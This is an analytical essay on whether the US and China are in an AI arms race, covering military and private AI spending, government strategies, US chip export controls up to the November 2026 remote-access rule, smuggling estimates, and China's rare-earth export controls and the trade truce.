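American companies have made less cautious comparisons. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI was seeking Pentagon work around that time and received a $249 million contract in 2022. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for his evidence, but it doesn't show that his claim was wrong.

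The American military budget grew abnormally fast in 2026, and whether it does so again in 2027 depends on the reconciliation bill. China's announced budget did not grow that fast in any year from 2023 to 2025. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether both countries' military AI spending is growing at the same time, let alone whether each side is reacting to the other.

### Private spending

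After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on the year before, according to Financial Times figures. That is half the whole Pentagon request and about twelve times the part of it for AI and command systems. Some of the money goes into warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked with American companies in China for 35 years, writes that US technology companies have committed over $800 billion a year to AI for 2025 to 2027. That figure is difficult to reconcile with the roughly $410 billion that the four largest spenders invested in 2025.

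None of this is military spending, so it does not count toward an arms race under Wallace's definition. Scharre would add that the companies are mostly building for paying customers, so the contest is an innovation race.

But Wallace could assume that a state which wanted more military power had to pay for it, since commercial shipping did not produce dreadnoughts. With AI, a government may get a powerful military tool from a commercial model whose development private investors have already funded. Graylin cites reports that US planners used Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for operations against Iran in 2026. If so, the military budget reflects only a small part of the cost of creating that capability. Low military spending is therefore weaker evidence against an arms race in AI than against one in ships.

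The model in the same example was about 20 months old, a shorter lag than the five to ten years Scharre estimates for the military. Graylin blames the delay on security certification, which can take over a year, and on removing the model's consumer safeguards. The delay is still longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, so Scharre's point about adoption holds.

This delay has more to do with budgets than with chips or electricity. According to Lackey, military commands mostly buy AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war has drained those accounts. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order and a national security memorandum telling agencies to adopt AI faster, but the $87.6 billion emergency request that followed included no dedicated money for the software. Lackey acknowledges that his employer, Onebrief, sells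 such software, so he has an interest in a new budget line. His account still shows how a country with the world's largest data centres can be slow to put AI to military use.

### What the two governments want

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan's opening sentence, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The reasons that follow are setting standards and gaining economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning in commercial terms, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

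In the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to build AI into a range of systems, predicted that military AI would be a race and concluded that "speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not reliably do what people intend). Scharre had warned about this kind of reasoning in 2021, and Armstrong and colleagues modeled the same trade-off between safety and speed.

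China's main public documents on AI since the 2017 plan emphasise economic use. The "AI Plus" initiative of 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, and its most urgent purposes, according to Transformer, are to support the economy and cope with an ageing population. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, makes a cautious commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Scharre does.

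The Chinese state has also not acted as though it were racing to AGI, and its actions are better evidence than its plans. Transformer reports no concerted effort to pool the country's compute under the government, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI.

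Economic plans are a poor guide to military intentions. A government can spread AI through its factories and its army at the same time, and would have little reason to describe the military effort in an economic plan. Scharre cites Chinese writers, one of them from an army college, who expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Graylin says the Chinese state can direct private companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

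China's modest aims may also come from necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on more compute would make little sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the reason, a better supply of chips could change the strategy. Several prominent Chinese scientists have an objection that more chips would not resolve. They doubt that larger language models lead to general intelligence, which they think requires a body that acts in the physical world.

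### Who is racing to general AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race to general AI is mostly among American companies. Much of the industry's history fits his view. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Researchers then left OpenAI to found Anthropic. A company with American rivals like these would have strong reasons to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

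The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said that they want to build AGI, and their companies react quickly to American progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Chinese companies are therefore in the innovation race, though they spend far less than American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger against the claim that the two governments are racing to AGI than against the claim that Chinese companies are competing for it.

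Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

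Later campaigns used the same argument against specific laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made much the same argument in advertisements. In its advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

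Companies that disagree about policy also invoke the same race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. When people draw opposite conclusions from the same premise, and those conclusions match their interests, the premise probably does little to explain why they hold them. Transformer also has an interest in this debate, because its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, as the article discloses.

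The evidence shows that companies used the China argument often and selectively. It does not show how many votes the argument changed, and some of those who made it may have believed it. One case suggests that the argument can also justify a decision after the fact. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks then cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right.

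### The case for calling it an arms race

Defenders of the term "arms race" can point to cyberattacks, where the comparison of AI with electricity is weakest. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software is much closer to a weapon than one that summarises documents, and the same model may do both. Anthropic's Mythos drew wide attention in 2026 for its hacking ability. Scharre himself expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, because software has no supply lines or terrain to slow it down. Graylin replies that such advantages are temporary, since OpenAI soon released a public model that did about as well on new tests. That makes a permanent lead unlikely, but it gives each government a reason to keep up, and a rival could do serious damage during a lead of a few months.

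Some American officials also describe their programmes as direct responses to China. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that China was "the main adversary" and that the United States had a lead of 6 to 12 months. Michael described a planned, partly autonomous interceptor in space that might destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He also wanted to update the department's rules on autonomous weapons because of adversaries' new capabilities and lessons from the Iran war. His testimony justifies an American system by a particular Chinese weapon, a link that spending totals cannot show, but it is not evidence of how China responds to American programmes.

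Government language has moved in the same direction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". By late September 2026 the White House had signed an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six technology companies and, as Axios reported, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", the Express Tribune reported. The American government now talks as if a decisive technology may be close, while the Chinese government mostly does not, at least in public.

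A race can nevertheless begin because one side believes in it. Arbel and Tokson reject the term as a description, but they think it may be becoming accurate because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, whose response then seems to confirm the original fear. German fear of French poison gas had a similar effect in the First World War. On this view, Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right about China's plans in 2025 and wrong about its plans in 2028, because Chinese leaders have read the American plans and may respond to them.

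There is a little evidence of such an effect. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, and it concerns regulation, not weapons. The evidence would be much stronger if China started a military programme on the scale of the AI Arsenal and officials in Beijing justified it by pointing to the American one.

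## US controls on AI chips, from October 2022 to the remote-access rule of November 2026

Besides funding its own military AI, the United States has tried since October 2022 to limit the compute available to Chinese developers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence and for which buyers. It has revised the rules for AI chips at least once a year since 2022. Several revisions closed loopholes that Nvidia or its Chinese customers had found in the previous rule.

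### How the rules measure a chip

The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. For the H100, which performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

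989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The same chip performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. Including the bit length keeps a chip's rating from depending on whether its manufacturer quotes the speed for shorter or longer numbers.

TPP measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. It does not account for how fast memory feeds the processor or how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia exploited both omissions.

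### Chips designed to fit under the threshold

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips with both a rating of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, had a rating of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, called the result the A800, and could sell it in China without a licence. It later turned the H100 into the H800 in the same way.

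Lennart Heim, then head of compute research at the think tank RAND, calls this a specification error. He argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that the two chips enabled DeepSeek's rise. Slow links between chips hinder training, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

A year later the bureau dropped link speed as a criterion and introduced performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into four small ones, each below the TPP threshold, and sold them together. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of link speed, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to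 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been obtaining chips through third countries.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, below two of the new thresholds, 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster, at about 4 trillion bytes a second compared with 3.35 trillion. It can therefore run at full arithmetic speed with about 74 operations for every 16-bit number it reads from memory, while the H100 needs about 590.

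This makes the H20 poor at training but good at running a finished model. To produce each new word for one user, a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory, and it does only about two operations with each. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the chip can work, and most of the H100's extra computing power goes unused unless the chip serves many users at once. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more words, so Heim criticised officials for taking months to act on the H20.

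| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed under the 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed under the 2022 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence needed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

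Any fixed threshold gives a seller a reason to offer the best chip that stays below it, and each of these thresholds left some useful property unregulated. The bureau could have set much lower limits, but those would also have covered ordinary processors and cost American companies more sales.

### Memory, foundries and a worldwide quota

In December 2024 the bureau targeted the parts and machines that China would need to make its own AI chips. It restricted high-bandwidth memory, added controls on chipmaking tools and extended US law to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry. The bureau also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, whose members need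 a licence to receive controlled American goods. But the plans had leaked in July, and Heim writes that Chinese companies used the interval to stockpile enough memory for the next few years.

In an even larger failure, TSMC made about 3 million processor dies for Huawei after a Chinese intermediary placed the orders. Heim estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s, whereas estimates of smuggling at the time were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. The bureau responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring factories to check more carefully who had designed a chip and what it could do.

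The same month, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for the most advanced AI chips almost everywhere. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy without limit, China and other countries under a US arms embargo would probably be refused, and every other country got a default quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The quotas were a response to rerouting and overseas data centres, but they also limited sales to countries that had done nothing wrong.

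Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 2025, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a banned military or intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Renting out chips for ordinary commercial use appeared to remain legal.

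### The H20 and H200

The administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then said in July that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for the licences. That agreement is hard to explain if the control was meant only to deny China the chips.

In January 2026 the administration eased export rules for a much better chip, the H200, which combines the H100's arithmetic speed with faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. This time the government set the threshold to fit existing chips. AMD's MI325X, the bureau's example, has a TPP of 20,919, while Nvidia's newer B200 has 36,000 and remains excluded.

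The conditions included testing by an independent American laboratory and security checks on the buyer. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. China could therefore buy at most one H200 for every two that American customers bought, even if Nvidia could make enough for everybody. This cap is the clearest sign in any of the chip rules that the US government cares about its lead as well as American sales. American customers can also buy newer chips, so the lead would be larger than two to one.

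China then in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips, the Hindustan Times reports. Chinese officials had reason to fear dependence on a supplier whose government had banned a chip in April and allowed it again in July. Enforcement seems to have been uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received official exceptions in 2026, and that authorities often ignored grey-market imports. Still, by 2026 American law was no longer the only barrier to Nvidia's chips entering China.

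### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can still rent time on one in another country. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had said in its guidance that export rules did not cover this service, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

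The bureau released a rule against large-scale rental in mid-November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Supporters had sought it for about a year. Unusually, the bureau said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

A scandal at Nvidia helps explain the timing of the remote-access rule. Its chief executive resigned days before the release, amid unproven allegations of espionage connected with Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The affair put the Commerce Department under pressure to act, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

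### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". The companies are those with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The trigger is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which for H100s means:

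12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore needs a licence to provide 758 or more H100s. The threshold is lower for newer Nvidia chips, at 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The abandoned Diffusion Rule had let a customer anywhere outside the embargoed countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

By the standards of frontier AI, 757 chips are very few. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At the same efficiency, a run that takes 68 days on that cluster would take about four years on 757 chips. The smaller number would still be useful for experiments or for running a finished model for customers.

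Several provisions are meant to prevent companies from avoiding the trigger:

- A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary itself is. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen is therefore covered.
- The rule also covers intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.
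- The bureau adds up the capacity of linked data centres, meaning sites that share work or resources as a single system. Two linked sites that each rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company provide 15.8 million TPP, and need a licence even though each alone is below the trigger.
- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips must get a licence itself.
- If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

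Under the provision on linked sites, a Chinese company could apparently stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. It could use them for separate experiments or to serve users, but could not combine them for one large training run without linking the sites.

Separately, chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but they are still subject to the rule on rental. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

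Data centres that were already providing computing power above the trigger have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The bureau will review applications case by case. It expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many it approves.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop or videos on a social network. It does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. Katten notes that the rule is inconsistent about the exemption. According to its introduction, providers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, while the regulation itself exempts them if the supplier files the required information.

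As written, the rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. A Chinese company barred from renting a thousand H100s in Malaysia could still rent them in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to address this.

The rule also makes it harder for factories outside China to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Huawei had used this route to get chips from TSMC. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule as well.

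The legal basis of the remote-access rule is less secure than its detail suggests. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over cloud computing, but Congress did not pass it. The bureau now also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Few companies had understood the 2023 rule that way, and a court may have to decide whether they should have.

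The bureau justifies the restrictions by citing military and intelligence uses, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the rule applies equally to a military contractor and a Chinese company that trains a model for office work. This is the problem Jervis described, in which a government that fears military uses but cannot tell them from civilian ones restricts nearly everything. Officials have not applied that logic to recommender systems, which use the same chips.

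### How much of China's computing power is affected

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that rented capacity makes up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. It estimates China's total for 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. Before the new rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with as much as 2.8 million rented.

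If the rule ended all rental and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, 32 percent less than the forecast 8.8 million. That would still be 30 percent more than the 4.6 million in 2026, compared with an increase of 91 percent without the rule. If computing power grew at a steady percentage rate over the year, China would be about seven months behind the forecast. This is close to the six months in ChinaTalk's title, but both figures describe a delay in computing power, which need not delay models by the same amount.

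Rented chips matter more than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a fifth of China's total but a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

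All these numbers are rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods, both of which put China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It presented that figure as correct only to within a factor of ten, mainly because nobody outside China knows how much compute the country rents or smuggles. It also estimated that more than a third of the total was rented. The later figure of a fifth comes from a new model, so it is not evidence that rental had declined.

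Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress assumes 276,000 for 2026, or 4 percent of planned American production. C4ADS, a non-profit group that tracks illicit trade, identified three main routes. It traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025, and found that Chinese research institutions had bought 56 chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The largest category was purchases through shell companies. Tom's Hardware puts the trade that C4ADS describes at billions of dollars. At $30,000 each, a billion dollars would buy about 33,000 chips, so it is plausible that tens of thousands of chips or more were smuggled. C4ADS counted only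 chips that the records name explicitly, so its investigation doesn't settle the yearly totals, and the real trade could be much larger.

### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the remote-access rule would probably slow development of the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Tencent expected little harm to its cloud revenue because that business mostly runs finished models, which it said domestic chips could handle. Oracle had also dropped a deal that month to rent Tencent 100,000 chips, ServerNews' *Tencent* reports.

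Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the rule would affect next year's products and services. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent in the next financial year and by more than 50 percent again in 2028. The Hong Kong news report *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*, from HK01, adds that Alibaba might lower its spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Wu thought computing power in China could be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

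Executives have reasons to reassure shareholders, so their admissions that training will slow are more credible than their confidence about revenue. Lau also predicted that the restrictions would help Chinese chips develop faster. He may be right, but the prediction would please Chinese officials and is a convenient argument against further American controls.

Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai may suffer more than Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, because they have no profitable shopping or games businesses to support them and need to keep releasing models to raise money. The three larger companies are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and can expect to get the best domestic chips first.

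### Slowing a rival or making it self-sufficient

Heim argues that a strong Chinese model does not prove the controls have failed. He compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not in large numbers or at low cost. He therefore expects the controls to limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that the chip shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and investing in protection against future sanctions.

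Critics answer that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. According to Expansión, only 2 of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. By November 2026 Alibaba was training its next model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and planned to use them for most of its training in 2027 and 2028. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

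The domestic share of the chips China buys can rise while the computing power it buys falls. If China buys 40 domestic and 60 foreign chips one year, and 60 domestic and 7 foreign ones a few years later, the domestic share rises from 40 to 90 percent while the total falls by a third. The share would rise whether the controls had helped Chinese chipmakers or only removed their competitors.

The new rule will probably add little to Chinese chipmakers' production in 2027. American restrictions send them buyers, but in late 2026 they seemed to lack the means to produce more chips, not customers. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory and difficulty in obtaining advanced chipmaking tools were holding back output, and Beijing had guaranteed them many customers by blocking the H200. New orders would therefore mostly lengthen the queue. The rule does give engineers at Alibaba and Tencent a strong reason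 to make their software work well on Chinese chips, and that experience would still be valuable once production grows.

On this evidence the controls can slow China in 2027 and make it less dependent on American chips by 2030. Selling China more of those chips might not keep it dependent, since it restricted the H200 when it could have bought it. A stronger test would compare China's chip production with forecasts from before the remote-access rule. The Institute for Progress expected China to have computing power equal to 8.8 million H100s in 2027, with 65 percent from American-designed chips and the other 3.1 million or so from mostly Chinese ones. If Chinese chips provide much more than that at the end of 2027, the critics' case is stronger. If they provide about 3.1 million and the total is well short of 8.8 million, the controls have slowed China without speeding up its chip industry,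 at least so far. Neither result would be strong evidence if the bureau grants most of the licences that data centres request before 17 February.

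## Rare earths and the trade truce

The United States controls sales of the most advanced AI chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that chip factories and power stations need. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of rare earths and other minerals in several steps. Three of those steps came within three days of a new American export control or tariff.

### What the minerals do

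Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with similar chemistry. Their most important use is in permanent magnets, which stay magnetic without an electric current. The strongest type combines neodymium, iron and boron, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps it from weakening in heat. The lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers use magnetic motors to position each wafer to within a few billionths of a metre. Hard drives and many cooling fans contain magnets too. Another rare earth, yttrium, protects the inside of the chambers where manufacturers etch chips and the blades of the gas turbines that generate electricity.

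Gallium and germanium are used in AI hardware but are not rare earths. Manufacturers use gallium nitride in efficient power supplies and gallium arsenide in lasers for the optical links between servers. Germanium goes into optical fibre, and chipmakers add it to the silicon in some of a processor's transistors to speed them up. A processor contains very little of any of these elements, so a shortage would probably affect AI through the machines that make chips and the equipment around the chips.

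China mines about 69 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report. It refines 91 percent of them and makes 94 percent of the magnets that use them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026). If these shares are comparable, other countries mine 31 percent of the ore but refine only 9 percent, so they send about 70 percent of what they mine to China. The American company MP Materials, which mines in California, also sold to China until July 2025.

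Refining is harder to replace than mining because the elements are chemically so alike. Refiners dissolve the ore in acid and mix the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each round multiplied the ratio between two elements by 1.5, getting from equal parts to 1,000 to 1 would take 18 rounds. A plant that separates many elements needs hundreds. Refining also leaves acidic and often radioactive waste. China bans exports of its separation technology, so a new refinery elsewhere has to develop its own or find another supplier.

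China's hold on gallium, a by-product of aluminium refining, is even stronger. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites a US Geological Survey estimate that China made 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025.

### Move and countermove

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. It had announced the requirement on 3 July, nine months after the first American chip rule and three days after the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, published its own controls on chipmaking machines. Later Chinese measures followed American ones closely:

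| American measure | Chinese measure | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: chip rule that ended sales of the A800 and H800 | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: controls on memory and chipmaking tools | 3 December 2024: ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
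| 29 September 2025: controls on companies at least half owned by a listed one | 9 October 2025: licences for five more rare earths and for some goods made abroad | 10 |

Chinese officials had probably prepared these measures in advance, since an export ban takes more than a day to draft, so the American measures explain their timing better than their content. Still, this is closer to action and reaction than anything in the two countries' military budgets. When China announced the December 2024 ban, its Commerce Ministry complained that the United States was abusing export controls. The United States also reacted to China when President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff a day after the October 2025 announcement.

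The April 2025 licences did the most visible damage. According to Antena 3, Ford temporarily closed its Chicago factory because it ran out of magnets, and its chief executive described the supply as hand to mouth. By then American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the mineral controls helped make the United States back down.

### Controls on goods made abroad

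The October 2025 rules copied two American methods for controlling goods made in other countries. Under the first, a foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products, such as some magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The equivalent American rule usually applies when controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of a product's value, though for some chipmaking equipment any amount counts.

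The second method covered goods that foreign companies made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. It resembles the American foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government control chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because TSMC uses American tools. China also applied its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company on its restricted list, ten days after the United States did the same.

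Under the rules, China would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips, the machines that make them, or AI with possible military uses. It would probably have refused foreign military users. Officials could hardly have traced ten cents' worth of metal through every foreign factory, but a manufacturer that ignored the rules would have risked losing its supplies.

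Export controls are much older than the restrictions on chips. HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii*, another summary of the BBC report, traces them to the early Cold War, when the United States set up a committee to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union.

### The Busan truce

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 percent and suspended its new rule on subsidiaries for a year. China promised to buy soybeans and suspended its October controls before the rules on foreign content had taken effect. It also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

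But China kept other mineral controls:

- Exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths listed in April 2025, which include dysprosium and terbium, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.
- General licensing of gallium and germanium also continues, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).
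- The December 2024 ban on sales to the American military remains in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) explains that China suspended only the second clause of that notice, and the military ban is the first.

Shipments to the United States have disappointed American officials. China exported 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, a record for those months, but only 9.6 percent went to the United States, according to the German investor site aktiencheck.de's *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026). That is about 4,000 tonnes, or 500 a month. August shipments were 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier, according to Financial Times reporting cited in MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026).

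Exports were at a record high, so a general shortage of magnets is unlikely to explain the decline in shipments to the United States. Some Chinese suppliers were refusing American orders because they feared their own government, according to three people cited in *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (Smith, 2026). A licensing system can therefore reduce trade even when officials reject few applications. Weaker American demand or a switch to other suppliers could explain part of the decline, but American officials were asking for more shipments, which suggests that buyers wanted them.

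### Whether the truce was extended

Accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026 seem to differ on the truce. Miller writes in *The chip war’s next battleground* that the summit ended without an extension of the truce. Other reports describe a truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

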